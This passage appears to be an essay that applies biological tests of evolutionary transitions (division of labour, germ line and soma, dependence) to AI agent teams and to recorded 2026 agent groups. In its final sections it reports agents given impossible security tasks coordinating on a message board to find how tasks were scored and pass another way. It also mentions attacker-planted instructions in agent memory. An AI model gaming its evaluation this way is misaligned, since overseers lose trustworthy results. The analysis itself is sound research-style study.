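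Selection on whole teams can also lead identical members to divide tasks. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* describes simulated robot teams selected only for the total number of items they collected. The experimenters didn't specify how to split the job, but the robots came to specialise in different parts of it. They divided only tasks, not reproduction, because all the robots in a team ran the same program, and copying a successful team's program passed on every member's program equally.

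### How far specialisation goes

Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, modelled when group members should divide a cooperative task and how specialised they should become. Large gains in efficiency and little conflict within the group usually favoured division of labour. Selection also favoured extreme specialisation, in which some members depend completely on the help of others. However, the University of Oxford's *The evolution of division of labour* explains that members may divide labour despite a lot of conflict if they can't survive or reproduce without cooperation.

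*Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms* reports simulations in which groups of less related microbes evolved fewer helpers and tended to assign roles at random. Selection should therefore favour sterile workers more readily in a team of agents started from one saved state than in a team started from several.

### Sterile programs that did the dirty work

Experiments with Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete, have produced both kinds of division of labour. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* (2012), Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues delayed programs whenever they switched between computational tasks. Groups of programs evolved to divide the tasks among their members, which coordinated through messages and their positions. When the delay was very long, many programs lost the ability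 to perform tasks by themselves.

A later experiment tested why some programs might give up reproduction as well. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, started from the idea that work can damage the information a cell would pass on. In real cells, for example, producing energy creates chemicals that harm DNA. The digital version worked as follows:

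1. A world contained 400 digital organisms, each with room for 25 cells. Every cell ran its own copy of a program.
2. Cells earned resources by computing nine logic functions. One function was harmless, but each use of the other eight could cause mutations in the cell's program.
3. When an organism had collected 500 units of resource, one of its eligible cells, chosen at random, founded a new organism, which replaced an existing one.
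4. All cells began as eligible. A cell could run an instruction that permanently excluded it and its daughter cells from being founders.

Goldsby and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times at each of several levels of damage. When work did no damage, sterile cells stayed rare. When each use of a damaging function gave every instruction in the program a 0.00075 chance of mutating, an average of 72 per cent of cells became sterile, and they did 99 per cent of the damaging work. Sterile cells performed an average of 64 damaging functions each, compared with 0.6 for eligible cells. At 10 and 100 times that level of damage, sterile cells were less common, because damaging functions ruined almost any program that used them.

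Cells divided tasks before they divided reproduction. In each of the 30 lineages at the 0.00075 level, some cells first took on most of the damaging work while they could still become founders. These cells later evolved to exclude themselves from becoming founders. Goldsby and colleagues confirmed that this order mattered by spreading the damage evenly over all eligible cells, however the work was divided. On average, only 6 per cent of cells then became sterile.

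Sterility also persisted despite cheating. When the experimenters disabled the self-excluding instruction in some cells, these cells at first became more common because they could now found organisms. But they passed their damage on to those organisms, and eventually they died out. The selfish line in the earlier example of agent teams founded from single agents also rises and then declines.

Having a soma, made up of sterile cells, helped cells take on more damaging work. In a world where some functions were far more damaging than others, a soma evolved in 27 of 30 runs, and in 24 of those 27 the cells came to perform the most damaging function. When cells could not become sterile, they came to perform it in three of 30 runs.

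Goldsby and colleagues supplied the instruction that cells used to exclude themselves from the reproductive line, as well as the rule by which organisms reproduced. Their experiment therefore shows when a soma is useful to an existing collective, but not how a collective begins. Moreno and Ofria's digital cells had no compartments, yet cells in a group's interior still reproduced less than cells at its edge, where a new cell was less likely to destroy a fellow member. The interior cells limited their reproduction but were far from permanently sterile.

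Agents do dirty work too, since one that spends a week reading web pages and error logs may fill its memory with mistakes, and perhaps with instructions an attacker planted. The software-repair firm would do better to found its next team from a clean saved state, but it doesn't need a sterile worker for this. It can save an agent's state on Monday, let the agent do the dirty work until Friday, and then fork the Monday state. A cell can't do this because it has no undamaged copy of its past self. The pressure that produced a soma in Avida should therefore be weaker among agents, unless the firm wants to pass on something the agent learned during the week.

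### Where an agent team might keep its germ line

The saved template looks most like an egg, because it does no repairs and the firm starts each new agent from it. But selection can't favour one team's template over another's if every team shares the same one. The template could serve as a germ line if each line of teams had its own version and new teams in that line inherited the changes made to it. It wouldn't matter much whether the operator or an agent made those changes, since mutations in an egg don't come from the body's efforts either.

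The shared store is a less obvious candidate for the reproductive line. It often carries more of the differences between teams than the template does, but it is a record rather than one of the parts. If all ten agents can write to it and the firm copies it into every new team, all ten contribute to the next generation. Such a team resembles *Eudorina*, in which every cell both works and reproduces.

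A third possibility is a small group of agents whose edits reach the next generation. Suppose the firm lets a planner and an archivist choose which notes go to new teams, and deletes the rest. These two control which notes are inherited, but the coders may have written them. If every new team's store includes a coder's note on fixing a bug, the coder has contributed to those teams, even though the archivist picked the note.

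A team can therefore have two lines of inheritance with different contributors. If the firm forks only the planner but copies the whole store, the coders leave no descendants by forking, but they still pass their notes to the next team. Nothing a liver cell does during an animal's life normally enters the egg in this way. To separate germ line from soma strictly, the firm would have to keep the coders' notes out of the next team's store, which would usually mean losing useful notes.

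### Why short-lived helpers are not yet soma

Many agent systems start helpers for a single task. A helper in Claude Code, for instance, does its work, reports back and ends without leaving any forks, while the parent continues. The helper looks very much like a somatic cell, which works and dies while the germ line carries on.

However, a somatic cell's ancestors all reproduced. In *Volvox*, the trait of producing sterile swimming cells spread because colonies that had it produced more colonies. A helper agent's sterility may have no such history. If its parent agent never founds another team, there is no next generation for the helper to be missing from, just as there is none for a calculator that someone switches off.

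The same helper could become soma without changing its behaviour. Suppose the firm founds new teams from the saved states of its best planners, and planners differ in a heritable instruction about when to start helpers. One planner reads every log itself, while another has helpers read them and keeps only their conclusions. If the firm founds more teams from the planners that use helpers, the use of sterile helpers will spread by selection. The helpers would then help the planner reproduce without reproducing themselves, as the swimming cells of *Volvox carteri* do for its eight large cells.

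Even then, the roles would probably be easy to reverse. Gao, Park and colleagues (*Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, 2021) found that a permanently sterile cell line evolves only under certain conditions, one of which is that changing cell type lowers the organism's fitness. Changing an agent's role, by contrast, takes only a one-sentence instruction. A helper whose role can be reversed this easily would not be soma by Boomsma's standard of irreversible commitment, though a standard that allows for degrees could count it as a weak case.

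### Measuring roles, founders and persistence

To find out whether the agents divide their tasks, an operator can measure how well an agent's identity predicts its job:

score = 1 − *H*(task | agent) / *H*(task)

As in Krakauer and colleagues' measure, *H* is uncertainty in bits. Here it is uncertainty about which task a randomly chosen job involves, measured before and after learning which agent did the job. Suppose half of a team's jobs are repairs and half are tests, so the uncertainty starts at one bit. If five agents only repair and five only test, knowing which agent did a job removes all the uncertainty, and the score is 1. If every agent does equal amounts of both, the score is 0. If 80 per cent of each agent's jobs are its main task, 0.72 bits remain and the score is only 0.28.

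The score is misleading when each agent does few jobs. If an agent does only one job, its identity predicts its task perfectly, so a team of single-use helpers scores 1 even if the operator assigned the jobs at random. For such helpers, the operator should use the role or saved state they started from as their identity. The operator should also shuffle the record of who did which job many times, recalculate the score each time, and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

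The next measure is the share of agents that contribute to the next generation. In *Eudorina* every cell contributes, while in *Volvox carteri* only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent do. A low share in a single generation isn't enough to show a reproductive line, because if a firm starts each team of ten from one randomly chosen agent, nine in ten agents will always contribute no forks. The same kind of agent must also start teams repeatedly. If two of the ten agents are planners, random choice would pick a planner to start about four of 20 new teams. If planners start all 20, the team has a reproductive line.

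The founders' descendants must also fill the other roles. A germ cell of *Volvox* produces both swimming cells and new germ cells. If planners give rise only to planners, and the firm starts the coders from a separate template, the team has two lines of descent. The operator should make the same count for notes by tracing which agents wrote the entries that new teams use.

Finally, the operator should remove the role instructions and see whether the roles persist. Davison and colleagues ran a similar test on *Eudorina elegans*, which normally has no soma. They put colonies in an ice bath for two hours and then looked for small cells that swam but did not reproduce.

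| Colonies with soma-like cells | After cold shock | Without cold shock |
|---|---|---|
| Treated generation | 51% | 9% |
| Their offspring | 57% | 19% |

Single cells separated from their colonies could also turn soma-like after a cold shock, so in the treated generation the change was each cell's own response to the cold. The offspring had never been exposed to the cold, and Davison and colleagues conclude that the colony's development produced the offspring's soma-like cells. But offspring colonies that had such cells did not pass the trait on to their own offspring.

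An operator's instruction is like the cold shock. To test its effect, the firm could delete all role instructions from a set of teams, keep the notes the agents wrote, and start two more generations from those teams. It would also need comparison teams with empty memory stores, because the model's training might lead any ten agents to divide the work in the same way. If the roles disappear at once, they came from the instructions. If they last for one generation and then fade, they are an after-effect that selection could not build on, like the soma-like cells of *Eudorina*. If they persist for both generations and differ between lines of teams as their parents' roles did, the teams are passing on their own division of labour.

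## Testing whether the agents could still work alone

A team may pass on its division of labour for generations even though each of its agents could still do the whole job. Such an agent could leave, find its own clients and produce forks, so it can succeed even if the team fails. An agent that can no longer work alone will have descendants only if the team does. Biologists therefore take lasting dependence as a sign that a transition is complete.

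*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for a transition. The first is dependence, which means that parts that could once reproduce independently can now do so only within the larger unit. The second is that the unit has hardly any internal conflict. Social aphids meet only the second condition, because the breeding females can still reproduce without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict, since 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens. Honeybees and the more complex termites meet both conditions.

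Dependence is always relative to a particular group. West and colleagues point out that a male lion needs a lioness and a supply of zebras, but this has no bearing on whether his cells depend on one another. Every agent needs electricity and a server, whether or not it belongs to a team, so only what it needs from the team counts as dependence on the team.

### Traits that are costly outside the group

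Young groups can break up as easily as they form. *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast* describes clump-forming yeast that evolved back into single cells when experimenters repeatedly kept only the cells still floating after the larger clumps had sunk. Cells can also benefit from leaving a group. When conditions don't favour mats, the glue-making *Pseudomonas* cells are about 20 per cent less fit than the smooth ones.

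In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that groups become harder to leave as cells acquire traits that help them in a group but harm them outside it, a process they called ratcheting. A summary by the Santa Fe Institute gives the example of programmed cell death in yeast. Dying cells create weak links where a large cluster can break into smaller, more sustainable ones, but a cell living alone gains nothing by dying.

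*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. Conditions alternate between favouring groups and favouring single cells, and a cell living in the way they don't favour loses 0.1 in fitness. A mutation that arises in a group adds some amount to the cell's fitness when conditions favour groups, and a fifth of that amount when they favour single cells. If the cell's descendants go back to living alone, they lose the full amount in both conditions. The table shows the effect of three mutations for which this amount is 0.03, about average for the model.

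| Fitness | Where groups do well | Where single cells do well |
|---|---|---|
| Group cell, at the start | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cell that has left, at the start | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Group cell, after three mutations | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Cell that has left, after three mutations | 0.81 | 0.91 |

At the start, leaving pays whenever conditions favour single cells. After three mutations it no longer pays in either condition. If *c* is the original cost of the wrong way of life and *S* is the total gain from the mutations, a return to single life becomes unlikely when

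1 − *S* < 1 − *c* + *S*/5, or *S* > *c*/1.2.

The left side is the fitness of a cell that has left, and the right side is the fitness of one that has stayed, both in the conditions that used to favour leaving.

In the simulations, groups that had spent longer in favourable conditions took longer to disappear when conditions changed, and some remained when the simulations ended after 300 rounds. When Libby and colleagues raised the original cost from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratchet made no visible difference over the period studied. The groups would then have needed 14 such mutations instead of three, according to the formula.

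A second kind of ratchet makes cells less likely to switch back. When conditions changed every ten generations and both ways of life had equal advantages, the best switching probability was about 0.2 per reproduction. Reducing the single cells' advantage from 0.10 to 0.07 lowered the best probability to less than one in a million, so the first ratchet can set off the second.

The model assumes that mutations helpful in a group are harmful outside it, and Libby and colleagues leave the question of how common such mutations are to experiments. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of microbes that feed one another, describes one such mutation in *E. coli* that evolved alongside another bacterium. The mutation made the *E. coli* secrete a sugar, and it spread because of what the partner gave in return, but it slowed the growth of *E. coli* living alone. The ratchet would harm slime moulds, which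 have to return to living as single cells to colonise new places.

An agent could acquire such a trait through one line of private memory. Suppose a coder's memory tells it to rely on the planner's map of the client's code instead of exploring the code itself. Following that line saves the coder an hour on every bug while there is a planner, but wastes time when there isn't one. Weeks of small, unrelated bugs might favour single agents, because reading teammates' notes would take longer than fixing the problem.

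### Escaping the ancestor's tradeoff

Bourrat and colleagues, who deny that the fitness of cells and groups can diverge, propose a marker based on what the parts gain by living together. A single cell often can't do two things well at once, so a group that does both well has broken a tradeoff that constrained its ancestor.

Their main example comes from cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis. Some also turn nitrogen from the air into a form they can use, but the enzyme for this doesn't tolerate oxygen, which photosynthesis produces. Species have dealt with the problem in different ways:

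- **Single cells of *Cyanothece*** photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night, so they are good at only one of the two at any given time.
- **Filaments of *Trichodesmium*** do both at once, in different cells that look the same. They perform moderately well at each.
- **Filaments of *Anabaena*** have specialised cells that only fix nitrogen and trade it for the carbon products of their neighbours. They do better still.

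Bourrat and colleagues expect a new group to improve quickly at first within the tradeoffs that limited its ancestor, and to break those tradeoffs later through rarer mutations. Two of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lines seem to have reached the later stage, because their mats lasted longer without containing fewer cells. But tradeoffs also break when no transition is under way, for instance in the evolution of new body plans, so Bourrat and colleagues do not treat a broken tradeoff alone as enough to show a transition. They think an unbroken tradeoff may mean that a transition is still at an early stage.

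Agents can satisfy the marker too easily. One agent with a limited context window has to choose between reading widely in a client's code and following one bug in detail. Two agents can do both immediately, before any selection has taken place. Bourrat and colleagues accept that cells, too, might already be flexible enough to divide labour as soon as they form a group. The firm should therefore look for a limit that constrained its first teams but does not constrain their descendants.

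A broken tradeoff also doesn't necessarily make an agent dependent on the group. A coding agent might learn a better way of sharing work that does it no harm when it works alone. Libby and colleagues' ratchet is about what an individual loses by leaving the group, so it is the better guide to whether agents could go back to working alone.

### Why parts become simpler

Parts tend to lose abilities during a transition. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) observe that mitochondria have come to depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, that cells in tissues can't survive alone, and that the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. They suggest this happens partly because simpler parts, though perhaps less useful to the whole, are easier to control and less likely to find ways of gaining at its expense.

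Parts can also become simpler by losing abilities that selection no longer maintains. *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution* (Deacon, 2022) links such transitions to this relaxed selection. West and colleagues give the example of corals that have lost the ability to make the amino acid cysteine, which their symbionts supply. An agent could lose knowledge the same way. If testers always set up the test environment, nobody will notice when a coder's instructions for doing so are left out of a summary of its private memory.

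An agent's weights do not shrink from disuse, so any simplification would have to appear in its memory, instructions or tools. An operator might also give the testing role to a smaller, cheaper model. That would simplify the part immediately, but it would be evidence of the operator's budget rather than of past selection on teams.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as an exception to the trend. People have become highly specialised, yet they keep general abilities and move between overlapping groups, which language helps to coordinate. Agents that share written notes may likewise remain capable generalists. The complexity of the parts is therefore only weak evidence of whether a transition has happened, and it is better to measure what the agents can do alone.

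### Taking an agent out of its team

Biologists measure dependence by removing one partner and seeing how much fitness the other loses. Fisher, Henry and colleagues compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017). Hosts lost the most fitness when the missing bacteria had supplied nutrients and been passed from parent to offspring.

The repair firm can run a more exact test, because it can copy one agent and put it in several situations at once:

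1. Choose a coder from a first-generation team and fork it three times. Each fork keeps the coder's private memory and instructions.
2. Put one fork in the team, with the live store. Have the second work alone with a frozen copy of the store, and the third alone with no store.
3. Start an outsider from the original template, on the same weights. It has never belonged to a team, and it works alone with no store.
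4. Give all four the same new jobs, tools and budget. The store must not already contain the answers.
5. Repeat the test with coders from later generations of teams.

A real test would need many coders from many teams. The scores below are made up to show how to read the results.

| Average score (invented) | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member in its team, live store | 70 | 76 | 80 |
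| Member alone, frozen copy | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| Member alone, no store | 50 | 41 | 30 |
| Outsider alone, no store | 50 | 48 | 45 |

The outsider never changes, but its score falls by five points, so the jobs must have become harder. The score of the lone member without a store falls by 20 points. Harder jobs account for five of those points. The other 15 are evidence of dependence, because they measure what members have lost relative to an agent that was never in a team. If the outsider's score had also fallen to 30, harder jobs would have accounted for the whole decline.

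The frozen copy of the store adds 14 points to a lone member's score in the first generation and 24 in the tenth, so members have come to rely more on what the store already contains. The advantage of working in the team with a live store, rather than alone with a frozen one, grows from six points to 26, so members have come to rely even more on their teammates' continuing work.

Rising team scores alone would not show that the agents had come to depend on the team. If members' scores in the team had risen from 70 to 80 while members working alone still did as well as the outsider, membership would have become more valuable, but the agents would have lost none of their original ability by leaving.

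Three further checks would make the result more convincing. The firm should delete any instruction that simply forbids independent work, such as an order to wait for the planner, and test again. It should give lone members a few days to adjust, because an agent that can relearn the missing skills in that time hardly depended on the group. It should also let successful lone agents fork, because West and colleagues' condition concerns reproduction. Ratcheting has occurred if, during a run of small, unrelated jobs, first-generation members leave more forks by working alone than by staying in the group, and tenth-generation members leave fewer.

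Repeating the test over generations matters even when the first members were designed to depend on each other. *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* describes *E. coli* and yeast that experimenters had engineered to need nutrients from each other. Both evolved to take up more effectively what the other supplied, and the *E. coli* gave more to the yeast to its own detriment. Selection may similarly deepen the dependence of agents that an operator designed to be unable to work alone.

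### The original weights are still on file

No matter how badly a tenth-generation coder does alone, the firm can start a capable general agent from the original template within minutes. The coder runs on the same weights as that agent, so clearing its memory and instructions may be enough to make it a general agent again. On this view, the agents' dependence is only a setting the operator can change.

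Libby and colleagues' model shows how serious the objection is. A cell that leaves its group keeps its group-adapted genes, so its fitness in the table is only 0.91 after three mutations. An agent from the archive has none of the corresponding changes, so its fitness would still be 1.00 where single life does well, compared with 0.92 for an agent that stayed. With the same numbers, the group would need 17 mutations instead of three before staying was better than going back to the original.

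An outsider's ability to reverse dependence is different from selection reversing it. Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022), in *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, studied two strains of *E. coli* that needed amino acids from each other. Either strain could grow alone if the experimenters added the amino acids it was missing, but without these additions the strains still depended on each other.

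The firm can test the difference by adding a few restored agents to its population without intervening further. These agents should compete with the teams for clients and forks under the same rules, including in periods that favour single agents. If they die out, selection would not undo the members' dependence even with independent agents in the population. If they spread, the dependence had lasted only because nobody had restored such agents from the archive.

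It also matters who can start new agents from the template. If the agents have permission to, a return to independent life is a variation the population can produce itself, like a mutation that turns a clump of yeast back into single cells. If only the operator can, each return is an outside intervention.

If we accept this reply, we can no longer claim that the agents' commitment is irreversible, so they can't meet Boomsma's standard while the file exists and someone can run it. That standard is hard for animals to meet too, at least over evolutionary time. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* reports that ants gained worker sterility 17 times and lost it 20 times, and West and colleagues note that some parasites have lost their mitochondria. But these lineages had to evolve to reverse their commitment, whereas an operator can reverse the agents'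 with a command. If the firm restarts its agents from the template every month, they lose any acquired dependence before it can build up, and the objection succeeds completely.

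## Applying the tests to recorded groups of agents

The repair firm's logs are perfect because the firm is a made-up example. Researchers who recorded real groups of agents in 2026 mostly wanted to know how well the groups worked, so their records contain enough information to decide some of the tests but not others. Three of the records are detailed enough to try the tests on: those of a simulated society of builders, a breeding programme for coding agents, and a message board that agents started on their own.

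### A society of builders

SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler presented in August 2026, puts hundreds of identical language-model agents into a simulated space with materials to build from. The agents invent devices and write controllers, the programs that run them. Each agent sees only what is near it, including whatever other agents have built or left there. The researchers then remove all the agents and test the devices in a simulator, under disturbances that the agents never saw. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) explains the design.

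For comparison, the researchers let isolated agents make many separate attempts and kept the best. The societies built a broader range of devices, and these held up better under disturbance, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Pal, Wang and Buehler, quoted in Downes (2026), call this "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Sharing helped most when success depended on building and maintaining many technologies, and least when the aim was a single record-setting object. Explicit ways of passing on culture led agents to collaborate more, but whether the devices worked better depended on which outcome the researchers measured and over what period.

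Sharing can also help agents find a single best result. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents searched for the best theoretical version of an exotic electronic state and did better than isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools. Each swarm was compared with only two isolated agents, so luck may account for part of the lead. The number of agents alone doesn't explain it, because in one series of searches the best score was 16.29 with five agents and 16.05 with 48, on a scale where an agent with no strong result scored 1. The agents also built on one another's findings. In that swarm of 48, twelve different agents set the 36 successive records. Sharing probably matters more when each improvement can start from the last one than when every attempt starts afresh.

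Nobody assigned roles in SwarmWorld, but some agents became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators. The roles could still have come from the model's training. Envisioning's *Emergent role differentiation* (2026) adds that agents moved between roles as the society's technology developed. The agents were generalists dividing up tasks, and no role gave an agent a special part in founding another society.

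No society founded another, so the societies fail the main test. The controllers are a better place to look for descent. Agents read and reran one another's controllers, and most reuse began when an agent saw a device rather than heard about it from another agent. If agents change the controllers as they reuse them, and reuse some versions more than others, the controllers are a Darwinian population with the society as their environment. A family tree of the controllers would show whether agents do this.

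The whole society may also be the wrong candidate for an evolutionary individual. Pal, Wang and Buehler describe it as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". It consisted of lasting neighbourhoods formed around particular technologies, with a few agents connecting them. If a neighbourhood split in two and each half kept its devices and habits, the neighbourhood would come closer to reproducing than the society did.

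The tests for dependence and for suppressed competition remain open. Dependence is about how members do alone, but the isolated agents were outsiders. Nobody took an experienced member out of a mature society and gave it work to do by itself. The agents also had no chance to compete for forks, so their cooperation isn't evidence that anything suppressed competition.

### Coding agents bred in pairs

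Breeding is the whole purpose of the system that Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe. They say that it treats a group of agents, not a single agent, as the fundamental unit of evolution. The heritable part of each agent is its framework, the code around the language model that sets its workflow and tools. Agents pass on this code but leave the model's weights alone. In the experiments, groups had two members, and a round went as follows:

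1. The system scored every agent in an archive and picked two parents.
2. From each parent it collected the past changes to its code, an attempt at a task the parent couldn't solve, and the log and result of that attempt.
3. Both parents received all of this material. Each then wrote changes to its own code, which produced one offspring.
4. The offspring took a set of programming tests. Those that ran and could do basic coding joined the archive.

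Weng and colleagues compared this with lone lineages, modelled on an earlier system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each parent in these lineages, taken one at a time, produced one offspring and learned only from its own record. Both methods evolved 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 40 on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages.

| | Pairs that pooled experience | Lone lineages |
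|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Weakest of the five best agents, SWE-bench Verified | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Ancestors of the best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 17 | 9 |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |
| Average rounds to repair a planted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The lone lineages had discovered the four tools their best agent lacked, but in branches that never led to that agent. For the last row, Weng and colleagues planted a fault in one agent's code. When the faulty agent could learn from a healthy partner, it recovered in one or two rounds in all five trials, whereas a faulty agent on its own took four to six rounds.

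Pooling experience therefore produces better agents. Whether it makes the pair a unit of selection depends on the scoring rule:

score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of tasks an agent solves. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents in the archive. Suppose agent A solves 60 per cent of tasks and has a novelty of 0.09, B solves 55 per cent with 0.16, and C solves 40 per cent with 0.25. Their scores are 0.18, 0.22 and 0.20, so the system picks B and C, although A solves the most tasks. The scores don't measure how well B and C work together, and the two may never have interacted.

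A rule that selected pairs could choose quite differently. The numbers below are invented and leave novelty aside.

| Pair | First agent solves | Second agent solves | At least one of them solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| C and D | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| E and F | 50% | 48% | 85% |

Ranking single agents favours A and C, while ranking pairs favours E and F, whose abilities complement each other. Weng and colleagues' system ranks single agents. It also breaks up each pair after one round, since the two offspring enter the archive separately and compete for places in the next pair. The agents are therefore the evolutionary individuals, and the pair is closer to two parents that exchange material and then separate.

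Later rounds may choose some pairs' offspring more often, giving those pairs more descendants, but the system chooses those offspring on their own scores. As in Shelton and Michod's herd of fast deer, the group does well only because its members do. And because any agent may pair with any other, a tool that one pair discovers can soon spread through the archive, which reduces the differences between groups that selection on groups would need.

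The system prevents one kind of free riding, because the program collects the records automatically and an agent can't keep its experience to itself. But the partners are still rivals. A healthy agent that helps a faulty one recover does no extra work, but it adds a competitor to the archive.

Both parents have offspring, as every cell of *Eudorina* does, so there is no reproductive line. Weng and colleagues did not measure whether partners take on different tasks. The agents do not need the group to do their work, since the best one scored 71.0 per cent on its own. Its ancestors needed the group only to improve quickly.

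The experimenters could easily turn the system into a real test of group selection by keeping a few dozen pairs together, scoring each pair on what it achieves jointly, and copying the best pairs whole. They could then regress the scores of offspring pairs on those of parent pairs and check whether selection produces agents that do well in their own pair but badly outside it.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

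In its July 2026 tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone on a computer-security task. It unintentionally gave many of them tasks that were impossible as set, and these agents were looking for another way to pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves into a group. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

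Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a newcomer that had the same task and a far larger budget left. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor and became the board's most active organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board was about a fifth on 9 July and about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

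The agents also made working rules. An agent could mark a shared file as its own, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared, and the one agent responsible for it did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put the copy in place. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

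Other attempts went worse. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, and agents sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one accepted a signature without checking it.

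Some conventions arose more than once. The first agent to open a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Five hours later, the main board had become too crowded to read, and another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. This time the idea spread. One agent looked into a neighbour's mailbox, copied the arrangement, and eventually had 124 entries in its own.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

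Self-sacrifice was the behaviour most like a transition. Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its score, while the results would help only the other agents. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer announced an experiment and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that its run had ended for good and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

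Hamilton's rule makes these sacrifices less surprising, because the volunteers often judged that they had almost nothing to lose. Some believed that they had already lost any chance of passing. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, then agreed under pressure because its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Another had proposed a series of such experiments but cancelled its own experiment minutes before it finished. It put the possible benefit below 5 per cent and the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 per cent. These agents were still weighing their own results against the group's, and they gave up far less than a honeybee that dies for its hive.

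METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride, and found that most shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return. This is good evidence of cooperation but weak evidence that something was suppressing competition, because a free rider could not have gained any forks. One agent's success did not lower another's score, either, and a general way to pass would have helped them all. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the board's largest project at its busiest time. Ninety-seven wanted to find out how their tasks would be scored, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, the collective or reciprocity. (An agent could have several motives.)

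Training may explain some of the cooperation. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR also warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, because the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about.

### What counts against a transition in July

About 95 per cent of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The mixture alone does not rule out the group being one individual, since a lichen also combines different organisms. But nothing linked the reproduction of the two models, so OpenAI could have launched another thousand copies of one and none of the other.

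OpenAI's control over the launches is a more serious problem. No agent on the board started another agent, and no agent got more successors by working well. The founder passed on a great deal of knowledge to its successor, but OpenAI had already started the successor for reasons unrelated to the founder, so the handover was more like training a replacement than reproducing.

The board did not descend from an earlier board either. Agents had used one in June, but OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the server. Some agents started a new board on 8 July, and about five hours later an agent that did not know about that one started the main board. Several OpenAI researchers said that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Boards made by models with this tendency will resemble one another whether or not one gave rise to the next. If training had rewarded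 runs that used boards, later agents could have inherited the habit through the weights, but the descent would then be between models rather than boards. METR did not investigate whether this happened.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply. The sudden end alone proves little about whether the group was an individual, since animals can die suddenly too. But the agents had set up nothing elsewhere that could carry on the board's way of working.

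The best evidence of inheritance comes from after 13 July, when a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages as the first wave had. The signing rule was still in use after most of the agents that made it were gone. But the board was the same one with new users, like an old colony that has replaced its zooids. The evidence would have been much stronger if a second board had started from the first one's rules and competed with boards that had other rules.

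### The three groups compared

"Not measured" in the table means the test applies but nobody collected the evidence. "None" means the design or the record shows that the answer is no.

| Test | SwarmWorld society | Pair of Group-Evolving Agents | July message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Agents and their devices, or one neighbourhood | Two agents, for one round | The board and about 1,200 users |
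| Reproduction of the collective | None | Partial: two offspring, which then separate | None |
| Inheritance between collectives | None, without offspring | Not measured for pairs; agents inherit code | None between boards; one rule passed to later users |
| Selection between collectives | None | None in the scoring rule | None |
| Selection within the collective | Not measured among controllers | Strong: the system ranks single agents | None among agents; not measured among conventions |
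| Suppression of competition | Not measured | Weak: agents must share but remain rivals | Not measured; no free riding noticed |
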